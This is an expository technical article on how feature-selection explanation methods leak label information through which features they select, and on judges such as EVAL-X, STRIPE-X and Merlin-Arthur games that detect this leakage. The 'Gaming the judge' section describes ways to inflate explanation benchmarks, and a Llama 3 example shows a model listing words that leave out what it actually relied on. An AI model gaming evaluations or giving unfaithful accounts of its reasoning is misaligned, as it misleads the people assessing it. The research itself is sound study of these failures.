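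This result guarantees only that some selector and predictor hide the switch that often and have a lower loss than the intended pair. Ellinson and colleagues point out that training may never find such a pair, and that other solutions may hide the switch on even more inputs. For example, where Lemma 2 applies, hiding it on every input gives an even lower loss.

The experiments fit this looser reading. Ellinson and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the same three synthetic datasets, where the switch is balanced. INVASE identified the switch on about 51% of inputs and L2X on about 58%, close to what the corollary suggests. But these datasets also meet the conditions of Lemma 2, so a fully optimised module would never show the switch. Jethani and colleagues had also measured mostly lower rates on them. When Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of features a correlation of 0.1, INVASE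 identified the switch on only 5.9% of inputs, averaged over one run per dataset. The 50% figure therefore doesn't predict how often a method will identify the switch, and it isn't an upper limit.

INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on the three datasets. It missed few relevant features other than the switch. If it had always included the switch, it would have found at least 99.8% on each dataset.

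### A definition of encoding

These results concern particular kinds of data and training. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that applies to any selector, however it came about. An explanation has two parts: the set v of shown features and their values a. Let E_v be 1 if the selector chooses exactly the set v for an input, and 0 otherwise. Someone who receives the explanation knows both parts, so the label has the probabilities

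p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1)

If only the values x_v = a are known, the label y has distribution p(y | x_v = a). An explanation is encoding if, for some set of explanations that occurs with probability above zero, y still depends on E_v once the values x_v = a are known.

Puli and colleagues show that this happens exactly when two conditions hold together:

- the shown values do not settle whether the selector would choose these features;
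- among inputs with these values, the label has different probabilities depending on whether the selector chooses them.

Both hold for the selector that shows only x1 or x2. For example, x1 = +1 doesn't determine whether the selector shows x1, because that depends on x3. When x1 = +1, the label is +1 with probability 100% if the selector shows x1 and 50% if it shows x2. These average to 75%, the probability given x1 = +1 alone.

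Now suppose the selector shows x3 together with the feature x3 points to. If the explanation is x1 = +1 and x3 = −1, the value of x3 already determines that the selector would choose this pair, so the first condition fails and the explanation does not encode. The second condition fails if the selector instead chooses between x1 and x2 according to an irrelevant fourth feature. The shown value doesn't reveal how the selector chose, but the choice is unrelated to the label.

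For an explanation that does not encode, the two probabilities are equal:

p(y | explanation) = p(y | x_v = a)

Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". A reader can interpret the shown values as if the features had been chosen before anyone saw the input. Even if a hidden feature influenced the choice, the choice provides no information about the label beyond what the shown values already provide.

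An explanation isn't useful just because it avoids encoding. A selector that always shows x3 never encodes, because its choice is constant, but x3 alone provides no information about the label.

Puli and colleagues use the definition to bring together three patterns from earlier work. In position-based encoding, the values of the selected features are irrelevant, as in the digit example. Their example is a selector that shows a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if a common cold is likely. In marginal encoding, the selector hides the switch and shows the feature it points to.

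Prediction-based encoding is harder to notice because the shown value does point towards the right answer. Suppose a review calls a film "not great" and someone's day "terrible". The selector can recognise from "not great" that the review is negative, but show "terrible" instead. That word doesn't describe the film, but it leads the reader to the right answer because it is a stronger sign of a negative review on average.

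Encoding can occur without a selector and a predictor trained together. Puli and colleagues asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list the words it had relied on. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and a second sentence either confirmed this or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked for every word behind the selection, but on more than 70% of the reviews Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film and left out the second sentence. When a review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 listed "hollow" if the second sentence confirmed the adjectives and "resplendent" if it swapped them.

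Puli and colleagues also construct a small model in which attention weights encode information through the choice of feature. The highest weight falls on x1 or x2 depending on x3, so an explanation that shows only the feature with the highest weight never includes x3.

### Telling the explainer which class to justify

Leakage can also occur when the explainer receives a class along with the input and has to find the features that support that class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call such methods class-dependent in *Don't be fooled*. These methods include LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. If the class supplied is the true label, the explanation can contain information that the input does not.

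Their proof uses an input with two features. The first, x1, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second, x2, is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (x1 + x2)/2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose x1 is 0.2, so that the label is 1 with a probability of 35%. The explainer may show one feature:

- if the true label is 0, it shows x1, and the reader correctly gives 0 a probability of 65%;
- if the true label is 1, it shows x2, which is uninformative, and the reader gives 1 a probability of 50% instead of 35%.

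Similar choices work for every value of x1. The true label never looks less likely than it does from the full input, and often looks more likely, so on average one feature predicts the label better than both together.

The effect comes from hiding evidence against the supplied class. Jethani and colleagues describe a patient who has a 55% chance of returning to hospital and whose notes say "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out the word "denies", the risk may appear to be 80%. The per-sample version of IBA gained accuracy in the same way when its search used the correct label.

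If the explainer receives only the input x, its explanations cannot predict the label y better on average than x does, because nothing computed from x can carry more information about y than x itself (the data processing inequality). The mask can still leak the answer. The selector in the digit example never received the true label, and its 96.0% accuracy was below the full model's 97.8%, but it conveyed information from the image through its choice of which pixel to show.

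Using the model's predicted class in place of the true label satisfies this limit, because the prediction is computed from the input. But individual explanations can still exaggerate. Jethani and colleagues give an example with three classes and two binary features, x1 and x2, where the first class is always the most likely. The explainer shows x1 if x1 is 1, and otherwise shows x2. The last two columns give the probability of the predicted class.

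| x1 | x2 | Share of inputs | Feature shown | From both features | From the shown feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | x1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | x1 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | x2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | x2 | 50% | 90% |

When the explainer shows x1, 75% is too high for some inputs and too low for others, but correct on average. The 90% in the last row is wrong because this explainer shows x2 only when x1 is 0, and the true probability is then 50%. It would be correct if the explainer always showed x2. This explanation is also encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, although here the shown value suggests too high a probability, and a reader could correct it by taking the choice of feature into account.

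Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. They gave each method the true label, then used a model trained on random masks to predict that label from the features the method ranked highest. On all three datasets, the model scored better with the top-ranked features from many of the methods than with all the features. Errors in the model could explain part of this. But with features chosen by methods that never received the label, the model exceeded its full-input score only slightly or not at all, which suggests that most of the excess came from leakage.

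As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which choose features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to those from the full input. Such a method has to keep evidence against the leading class as well as evidence for it. When the class-dependent methods received the predicted class instead of the true label, the distribution-aware methods did better on average for the heart recordings and retinal images, but worse for the discharge summaries. They point out that the distribution-aware methods they tested do not optimise the evaluation score directly.

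A class-dependent explanation is still appropriate if the question is about the same class for every input. For example, a chemist may want to know which parts of each molecule raise the predicted chance that it stops a bacterium from growing. The class is the same for all molecules, so the choice of class reveals nothing about any of them. The explanation can still leave out the parts that lower the chance, so the chemist should not use it to judge how likely a molecule is to work.

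## Detecting and preventing leakage

When L2X showed its predictor only one pixel of each digit image, the predictor was highly accurate, but users could not tell from its accuracy that the pixel's position encoded the answer. Users can detect such a code by scoring the explanations with a separate model that had no chance to learn it. Designers can also change the training so that encoding the answer brings no advantage.

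### EVAL-X: a judge trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues call their judge EVAL-X. It works in three steps:

1. For each training example, toss a fair coin for every feature and hide the features that come up tails.
2. Train the judge to predict the label from what remains, by maximising the average of log q(y | x masked by r), where r is the random mask.
3. Run the selector on test inputs, mask them as it decides, and measure how well the judge predicts their labels.

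The coin tosses are independent of the image, so any given pixel is visible for 7s as often as for 3s. The positions of the visible pixels therefore give the judge no information about the digit. For every set of features R, the judge's best possible output is p(y | x_R), the true probabilities given the shown values alone.

A real judge only approximates these probabilities. On their synthetic datasets with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 models, one for each possible set of features. EVAL-X's AUC was at most 0.027 lower on the first dataset and at most 0.005 lower on the other two (guessing scores 0.5). The ranking of the four methods changed only on the first dataset, where L2X and INVASE swapped places.

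The table shows the results for the handwritten digits, with the jointly trained BASE-X for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A classifier that always predicted "1" would be about as accurate as EVAL-X was on the pixels L2X selected, because 11.35% of the test images are 1s.

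The other drops are harder to interpret. With 784 pixels, each shown with probability 1/2, nearly all training masks show between 350 and 434 pixels, so EVAL-X is hardly trained on small sets. INVASE's selector showed much the same pixels for every digit, and a selector that always shows the same set cannot leak anything. Either small variations in INVASE's masks encoded the label, or part of its drop comes from EVAL-X's weakness on sparse masks. Drawing a new masking rate for each example, as Zhang and Bates did, would give EVAL-X more training on small sets.

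### Why retraining on the selector's own masks fails

An older test, ROAR (remove and retrain), also trains a new model on masked inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 because a model trained on whole images may respond unpredictably to masked ones. But Jethani and colleagues point out that ROAR trains the new model on the masks that the explanations produce. With L2X's masks, that model would receive one pixel per image, at a position that depends on the digit. It could learn to infer the digit from the pixel's position, as L2X's predictor does, and its high accuracy would make the explanations look good.

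Puli and colleagues analyse ROAR in its other form, which retrains on what is left after removing the explanation. A good explanation should leave nothing that helps predict the label. In the three-feature example, where the label is x1 if x3 is negative and x2 otherwise, consider a selector that shows only x1 when x3 is negative and only x2 otherwise. If x3 is negative, removing x1 leaves x2 and x3, which contain no information about the label. ROAR therefore gives this selector the best possible score, although it never shows x3, on which the label also depends. Puli and colleagues prove this for a noisy version of the example and show that FRESH, a related test that deletes the features instead of masking them, fails in the same way.

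### REAL-X: training the predictor like the judge

REAL-X, also by Jethani and colleagues, builds the judge's training into the masking module:

- the predictor maximises the average of log q(y | x masked by r), with random masks r;
- the selector maximises the average of log q(y | x masked by s) − λ|s|, with its own masks s.

The second objective updates only the selector. If the selector starts to show a certain pixel for images of 7s, the predictor does not learn to answer "7" when that pixel is visible, so this pattern does not improve the selector's objective. Jethani and colleagues found that it makes little difference whether the two networks train side by side or the predictor trains first.

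REAL-X's accuracy on the digits still fell by seven points under EVAL-X, although EVAL-X and REAL-X's own predictor were trained in a similar way. This is probably because the selector learns which pixels suit one particular predictor and its mistakes, and a second network makes different mistakes.

On the three synthetic datasets where L2X and INVASE often left out the switch, REAL-X included it for every input. But REAL-X's selections also contained a larger share of irrelevant features, up to 10.7% compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

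EVAL-X's accuracy barely reflected this improvement. On the first dataset it was 68.6% for REAL-X and 68.4% for L2X, which had shown the switch on only 24% of inputs. The three-feature example suggests why. If a selector shows only the feature x3 points to, the judge's best guess is the shown value, which always equals the label. The judge is always right but gives the label a probability of only 75%, so the leak shows up in its probabilities but not its accuracy. The AUC, which depends on how the judge ranks its predictions, separated the methods better (0.774 versus 0.742).

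Jethani and colleagues also trained the four methods on 5,000 chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart. About half of the images showed one, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%.

Two radiologists then examined 50 test X-rays, with each method's selections shown in random order. They ranked the selections by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X mostly showed the margins of the heart, where a radiologist looks. The ranking is strong evidence that REAL-X's selections made more medical sense than the others. It does not establish that a classifier would use the same regions, or that the selections were sufficient, since the best of four poor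 selections would still rank first.

REAL-X's predictor is hard to train because it must work with any set of features, and the number of possible sets doubles with each feature added. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X quickly lost accuracy as they raised the penalty per feature. They attribute this to the predictor's training, in which about half of the features are visible at any time.

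### Hide&Seek: hiding the fact that a feature is hidden

Hide&Seek, which Ellinson and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, goes back to training both networks together. Its selector (Hide) outputs a soft mask m, and its predictor (Seek) receives

z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂

where x̂ contains a random value for each feature, drawn from that feature's column in the training data. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty on the average mask value, and the penalty's weight grows with the square of the number of passes completed. Every step has a gradient, so the module needs no special estimator. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value exceeds 0.5.

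Replacing hidden features with random values makes it harder for the predictor to use the mask as a signal. Suppose a selector in the three-feature example always shows x1 and x2 but hides the switch, x3, whenever it is negative. If hidden features become zero, the predictor can treat a zero as a sign that x3 is negative and lose no accuracy. If they become random draws of +1 or −1, half of the hidden values turn into +1 and look like visible ones. When the predictor receives +1, x3 is positive only two-thirds of the time, so the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%.

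On the same synthetic datasets, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the switch on a median of 100% of inputs, compared with about 58% for L2X and 51% for INVASE. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds, far less than REAL-X or INVASE, partly because its networks were smaller. They had about 3,000 adjustable weights, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE.

INVASE and REAL-X performed differently in the two studies. The table gives the share of relevant features each method found and, in brackets, the share of its selected features that were irrelevant.

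| Method | Tested by | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | Jethani and colleagues | 80.6% (1.3%) | 80.4% (3.1%) | 86.3% (1.1%) |
| INVASE | Ellinson and colleagues | 90% (4%) | 83% (1%) | 90% (9%) |
| REAL-X | Jethani and colleagues | 98.4% (10.7%) | 96.7% (6.3%) | 93.5% (2.6%) |
| REAL-X | Ellinson and colleagues | 98% (15%) | 88% (9%) | 91% (4%) |
| Hide&Seek | Ellinson and colleagues | 99% (4%) | 97% (3%) | 98% (4%) |

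The studies used different network sizes, training times and penalties. For example, Jethani and colleagues trained INVASE for 1,000 passes with λ between 0.15 and 0.2, while Ellinson and colleagues used 10,000 passes and λ = 0.1. Hide&Seek's figures can therefore be compared only with others from its own study. In that study, Hide&Seek found only negligibly more relevant features than REAL-X on the first dataset, but REAL-X selected many more irrelevant ones.

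Results on real data were more mixed. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card holders and replaced the true labels with artificial ones, so they knew which columns mattered. Three sets of labels each came from a single formula. In the other three, the customer's age determined which of two formulas applied. The table gives F1 scores for finding the relevant columns.

| How the label arises | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
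|---|---|---|---|
| formula 1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| formula 2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| formula 3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| age switches between 1 and 2 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| age switches between 1 and 3 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| age switches between 2 and 3 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

INVASE did much better on formula 2, which uses customers' bills from four consecutive months. Bills from neighbouring months are highly correlated, so a model can use one in place of another. This may be why Hide&Seek had the best AUC on these labels (0.885, against INVASE's 0.863) while often choosing the wrong columns. When age acted as a switch, Hide&Seek came first each time. On the true labels, which record whether customers defaulted, Hide&Seek and INVASE predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 0.770 and 0.771.

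INVASE also did better than Hide&Seek on one switch task, dataset 3, when Ellinson and colleagues added 89 columns of noise to the synthetic data. Its F1 score was 84, compared with 70 for a single Hide&Seek model and 75 for the average of ten. Preventing leakage removes one cause of bad explanations, but a method can still confuse correlated columns or pick up noise.

### What random draws rule out

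Ellinson and colleagues give a theoretical argument for when leakage becomes impossible. If z has exactly the same distribution as real inputs, the predictor cannot tell which values are real and which are replacements. For a set S of shown features and a mask of zeros and ones,

p(z) = p(x_S) × p(replacements | x_S)

This equals p(x) only if the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden features given the shown ones, which means conditional draws.

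Hide&Seek departs from this ideal in two ways. First, it draws each column separately, which breaks correlations. If x2 always equals x1 in the data, a separately drawn x2 will differ from x1 on half of the inputs, and the predictor can learn that a difference means something is hidden. Second, it uses soft masks, whose blended values follow a different distribution from real ones, most obviously in yes/no columns.

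However, the argument treats S as fixed, while a selector chooses S after examining the input. Suppose a table has nine columns unrelated to the label, each +1 or −1 at random. If the label is +1, the selector hides every −1 in these columns, and if the label is −1, it hides every +1. Conditional draws then replace each hidden value with a new random +1 or −1. Each column now matches the label 75% of the time, and a majority vote over the nine is right 95% of the time. EVAL-X would expose this leakage, because the shown values, ignoring how they were chosen, predict the label no better than chance.

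The guarantee does hold if the selector's choice of S depends only on the values it shows. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for knockoffs, another kind of replacement they tested. Swapping real values for knockoffs leaves the data's distribution unchanged for any fixed set, but not for a set chosen based on the data. In their experiments, knockoffs did no better than separate draws, and on dataset 3 they found fewer relevant features (89% instead of 98%).

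So the case for Hide&Seek rests on its results. When Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of synthetic features the same correlation, from 0 to 0.9, it still identified the switch on at least 99.4% of inputs. They argue that exploiting random draws is hard in practice, because the predictor would first have to learn how all the features normally vary together. The code with nine columns would also incur a large penalty, since it shows about half of them. But counting how often a method selects the switch can detect only one kind of leak.

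### Gaming the judge

Researchers can also design a selector to score well with a judge. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, with EVAL-X as the judge and a film-review classifier that was 92.5% accurate. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

Their simplest selector takes the classifier's answer, "positive" or "negative", and shows the words in the review most typical of that answer in the training data. It uses no other information about the classifier. EVAL-X's accuracy on these explanations was 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues count a code as detected if accuracy drops by more than 10%, so the explanations with ten or more words passed.

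Someone with a copy of the judge can try the words of a review until they find one for which the judge gives the classifier's answer, and then show only that word. The judge will agree with the classifier on every review that contains such a word. To do this without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and chose the word by combining their votes. The real EVAL-X scored 84.0% on the resulting one-word explanations, and the matching predictor scored 89.0%.

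The judge is right to use a word like "terrible" as evidence of a negative review. The explanation therefore has some value as a description of the data, but none as an explanation of the classifier, because the selector would have shown the same word whatever the classifier had relied on.

Scores that use the explained model as its own judge are even easier to inflate. ERASER, a set of benchmarks for text, measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

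- sufficiency = confidence from the explanation alone − confidence from the full text
- comprehensiveness = confidence from the full text − confidence from the text without the explanation

Hsia and colleagues put a detector in front of the model to identify whether an input is a full text, an explanation alone, or a text without its explanation. The detector passes full texts to the model unchanged, so the model's predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stay the same. It outputs complete confidence in the predicted label for an explanation alone and zero confidence for a text without its explanation.

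The two scores add up to at most 1. On the film reviews, the trick raised the total for LIME's explanations from 0.37 to 0.82. It raised the total for explanations that highlighted random words from −0.05 to 0.77, higher than any method scored without it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, LIME's total reached the maximum of 1.00. The trick works because masked texts look different from whole ones, and it requires control over the model. It would not work on EVAL-X, which is a separate model.

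### STRIPE-X: a penalty for leakage

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a score to be safe against such selectors. An explanation encodes if its choice of features adds information about the label beyond the shown values. A score is a weak detector if no explanation with the highest possible score encodes, and a strong detector if it also ranks every explanation that does not encode above every one that does.

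EVAL-X is provably a weak detector when it has the true probabilities and the score is the average of log p(y | x_S). An explanation reaches the maximum score only if the shown values predict the label as well as the full input does, so the choice of features cannot add information about the label. But short explanations usually cannot reach the maximum, and EVAL-X is not a strong detector because, below the maximum, a leaking explanation can score higher than one that does not leak.

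To correct the ranking, Puli and colleagues measure the leak directly. Their ENCODE-METER is the mutual information between the label and the fact that the selector chose this set, once the shown values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. STRIPE-X subtracts it from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

The table applies both scores to the three-feature example, in bits and with α = 20, the weight that Puli and colleagues use.

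| Selector | Judge's accuracy | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shows x3 and the feature it points to | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always shows x1 | 75% | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| shows only the feature x3 points to | 100% | −0.42 | 0.31 | −6.64 |
| shows x1 for one label and nothing for the other | 62.5% | −0.91 | 0.91 | −19.02 |

EVAL-X ranks the selector that hides the switch above the one that always shows x1, although only the second accurately represents what its feature can predict. STRIPE-X ranks them in the opposite order.

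STRIPE-X also has a threshold of −H(y), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the input. For a balanced yes/no label, the threshold is −1 bit, or −0.69 with natural logarithms. Non-encoding explanations score at least this much, so a lower score is a sign of leakage. A higher score does not rule out leakage, because a small leak brings the score below the threshold only when α is large. For a balanced yes/no label that the input fully determines, α = 20 is guaranteed to catch only leaks of more than 0.05 bits.

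To estimate the ENCODE-METER, Puli and colleagues train a classifier to predict, from the shown values, whether the selector would choose that set of features. The classifier predicts once with the label and once without it. If the label changes the prediction, the selector's choice carries information about the label.

The scores were tested on images made of four patches, two with pictures of cats or dogs and two with a colour. The colour determines which picture supplies the label. A higher score is better, and the threshold for STRIPE-X is −0.69.

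| Patches shown | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| the colour and the picture it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the same picture | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| only the picture the colour points to | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| the patch that best suggests the right label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| a patch whose position stands for the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

The last three selectors leak, and only STRIPE-X puts all of them below the two honest ones.

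Puli and colleagues also found a leak in REAL-X. When they limited it to one patch per image, it always selected the picture that the colour pointed to and never the colour. In a simulation with five features and a limit of one, it likewise left out the switch on at least 80% of inputs. These results are consistent with the perfect switch results of Jethani and colleagues, who let REAL-X select as many features as it needed. The separate predictor prevents the two networks from developing a shared code, but the selector still receives the whole input and selects the one feature that makes the right answer look most likely. In the three-feature example, the same thing happens without a strict limit if the penalty per feature is between 0.415 and 0.585 bits.

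All these scores depend on how well the judge estimates probabilities. Puli and colleagues describe a judge that wrongly treats one irrelevant feature as proof of "yes" and another as proof of "no". A selector then gets a perfect EVAL-X score by showing whichever irrelevant feature matches the label. The ENCODE-METER also relies on a trained classifier, and a high α multiplies its errors. An auditor who wants to explain a model rather than the data also has to train the judge on that model's outputs instead of the true labels.

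STRIPE-X needs only the inputs, the labels and the selected features, so it also works for explanations written by a language model. Llama 3's explanations of film reviews usually left out the sentence that acted as a switch, and they scored −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Puli and colleagues had written the prompt to prevent such leaks. They suggest that better explanations may require searching extensively for prompts or training the model further, with STRIPE-X as the guide.

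## Guarantees from an opposing selector

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X depend on a trained judge's probability estimates, which nobody can check because the true probabilities are unknown. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) avoid these estimates by adding a second selector that tries to mislead the predictor. They use two error rates measured on test data to derive a lower bound on how informative the shown features are. The bound also depends on two quantities that are much harder to measure.

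The names come from a protocol in complexity theory, in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power. The classifier has three parts:

- Merlin is a selector that shows features supporting the true class.
- Morgana is a selector that shows features of the same input to make the predictor name a wrong class.
- Arthur is the predictor. It receives one set of features without knowing which selector chose it, and either names a class or answers "don't know".

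Morgana can choose which features to show but cannot change their values. After training, Merlin and Arthur make the predictions without Morgana.

### How cheating collapses

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of boats and islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. Without Morgana, Merlin can show the sea in every boat picture and the sky in every island picture. Arthur then classifies every picture correctly from features that say nothing about the class. Morgana makes this code fail:

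1. Morgana shows the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur answers "island".
2. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" when it receives only sea or sky.
3. Merlin's code no longer produces correct answers, so Merlin learns to show the boat or the island itself.
4. Morgana cannot show a boat from a picture without one, so Arthur can safely accept a boat as evidence.

The same happens to the code in which the position of one pixel stands for a digit, because Morgana only has to show the pixel for a different digit.

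During training, Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) × [−log P(true class)] + γ × [−log( P(true class) + P("don't know") )]

where the first bracket uses Merlin's features and the second uses Morgana's. Merlin tries to lower the first bracket and Morgana tries to raise the second. Answering "don't know" therefore costs Arthur nothing on Morgana's features but a lot on Merlin's. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 to put more weight on resisting Morgana.

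Each selector can be a network that outputs masks or an optimiser that searches for the best mask for each input. When Merlin is an optimiser, it needs the true class to compute its loss, so the share of correct answers is not the accuracy to expect on unlabelled inputs.

### Earlier games

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already used an opposing selector for text. Its method, CAR, has three players for each class. One generator selects words from texts of that class, another selects words from texts of the other class, and a discriminator tries to tell the two selections apart. If the first generator marks positive reviews by selecting a comma, the second can copy it by selecting commas from negative reviews, and the comma no longer helps the discriminator. A word that is much rarer in negative reviews is harder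 to copy.

Chang and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to select words that occur more often in the class than outside it. The proof assumes that words occur independently of each other and that each generator decides whether to select each word without regard to the others. It does not quantify the results for players that fall short of the best strategy.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a single prover that always argues for "yes". The prover therefore helps the verifier when "yes" is correct and misleads it otherwise. They show that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier does, the equilibria are exactly the reliable protocols. If the prover does, its best strategy is to reveal nothing. If both commit at the same time, the game can also reach an equilibrium in which the verifier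 ignores the prover.

In one test, the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image, but could process only part of the image. The prover's messages indicated where to look. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and optimised these messages to make it answer "yes". A verifier trained with a purely helpful prover accepted every false claim, while one trained in the game rejected almost all of them.

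This analysis assumes that a perfect protocol exists, which is often untrue when the mask is small. *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) applies a similar game to school mathematics, with a language model prompted to write either helpful or sneaky solutions.

### Completeness, soundness and precision

Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class, so "don't know" counts as a success. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues use the figure for the worse class. The completeness error is denoted ε_c and the soundness error ε_s. Both measures matter because an Arthur that always answers "don't know" would have perfect soundness but zero completeness.

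The bound concerns a third quantity, precision. Take an input y and the features M(y) that Merlin shows. Then draw another input x at random from all those with the same values for these features. The precision is the probability that x and y belong to the same class, and the average precision is

Pr(M) = average over y of P( class of x = class of y | x contains M(y) )

The second input only has to contain the features, whether or not Merlin would have shown them there. Information that Merlin conveys through its choice of features therefore does not raise the precision.

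With two balanced classes, uninformative features have a precision of 50%, and features that settle the class have a precision of 100%. The average precision also limits the mutual information between the features and the class:

information ≥ H(class) − H_b(Pr(M))

Here H(class) is the prior uncertainty about the class, and H_b(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability p.

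The table applies these measures to the three-feature example, in which the label is x1 if x3 is negative and x2 otherwise. Its values hold if Arthur accepts whatever evidence Merlin uses and Morgana may show as many features as Merlin.

| What Merlin shows | Completeness | Soundness | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and the feature it points to | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| only the feature x3 points to | 100% | 50% | 75% |
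| always x1 | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| x1 for one label and nothing for the other | 100% | 0% | 56.25% |

When Merlin hides the switch, Morgana can show Arthur the feature that x3 does not point to, which misleads him on every input where x1 and x2 differ. When Merlin's choice alone encodes the label, Morgana can mislead Arthur on every input. Measuring soundness reveals both problems, which completeness does not detect, and doesn't require estimating a probability such as p(y | x_S).

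### The guarantee against a perfect opponent

Theorem 2.7 of Wäldchen and colleagues assumes that Morgana finds misleading features whenever they exist. Arthur fails on an input if it does not name the correct class from Merlin's features, or if Morgana can make it name the wrong one. For a given Merlin, let ε_M be the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails. By the theorem, Merlin's average precision is 100% on some set D′ that contains at least a share 1 − ε_M of the inputs.

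The proof starts by removing every input on which Arthur fails, which leaves D′. Suppose that two inputs in D′, x and y, belong to different classes, and that x contains the features Merlin shows for y. Arthur accepts these features as evidence for y's class, so Morgana could mislead him by showing them from x. But then x would already have been removed. Merlin's features therefore always determine the class within D′.

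It would be simpler to say that the average precision over all inputs is at least 1 − ε_M, but this is false. Wäldchen and colleagues show why with a dataset of 14 images:

- Class A has six images with one fish each, all different, and one image with six different fruits.
- Class B has six images with one of those fruits each, and one image with all six fish.

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever the image contains one, and Arthur accepts them as evidence. This fails only on the two crowded images, so ε_M is 1/7. But each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so the average precision over all 14 images is 50%. On the 12 images with a single item it is 100%, which matches the theorem.

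### The guarantee against a realistic opponent

The fish work as a code because they are spread over many images in one class and packed into a single image in the other. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures this imbalance. For a set of features F, a feature z in F and a class l, compute

P(x contains z | x is in the other class and has a feature from F) / P(x contains z | x is in class l and has a feature from F)

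The next step is to average this ratio over the inputs in class l that have a feature from F, using the feature with the highest ratio for each input. κ is the largest average for any class and any set F. For the fish and class A, the numerator is 1 because the only class B image with any fish contains all of them. The denominator is 1/6, so κ is 6.

A real Morgana may also miss misleading features. The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana with Merlin on inputs that contain features Merlin successfully uses as evidence for a class l. For each of the two classes, the comparison is a ratio: Morgana's success rate at convincing Arthur of l on these inputs when they are outside the class, divided by Merlin's when they are inside it. α is the lower of the two ratios. Morgana does not need to find evidence that Merlin could not find.

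Theorem 2.11 combines these quantities. If B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one, then

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [ 1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s / B ]

The proof considers all the features that convince Arthur of a class. High completeness means these features cover most of the class, and high soundness against a capable Morgana means they cover little of the other class, so as a group they indicate the class well. κ limits how much worse individual features can be than the group at indicating the class.

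Suppose the classes are balanced, completeness is 95%, soundness is 98%, and both κ and α are 1. The fraction is then 0.02 / (0.95 + 0.02) ≈ 0.021, so the average precision is at least 0.95 − 0.021 = 0.929. The table gives the bound for other values.

| κ/α | Average precision | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.929 | at least 0.63 bits |
| 10 | at least 0.776 | at least 0.23 bits |
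| 39 or more | no useful bound | no useful bound |

The guarantee depends on κ and α only through their ratio, so a Morgana with a tenth of Merlin's success rate weakens it as much as a κ of 10 would.

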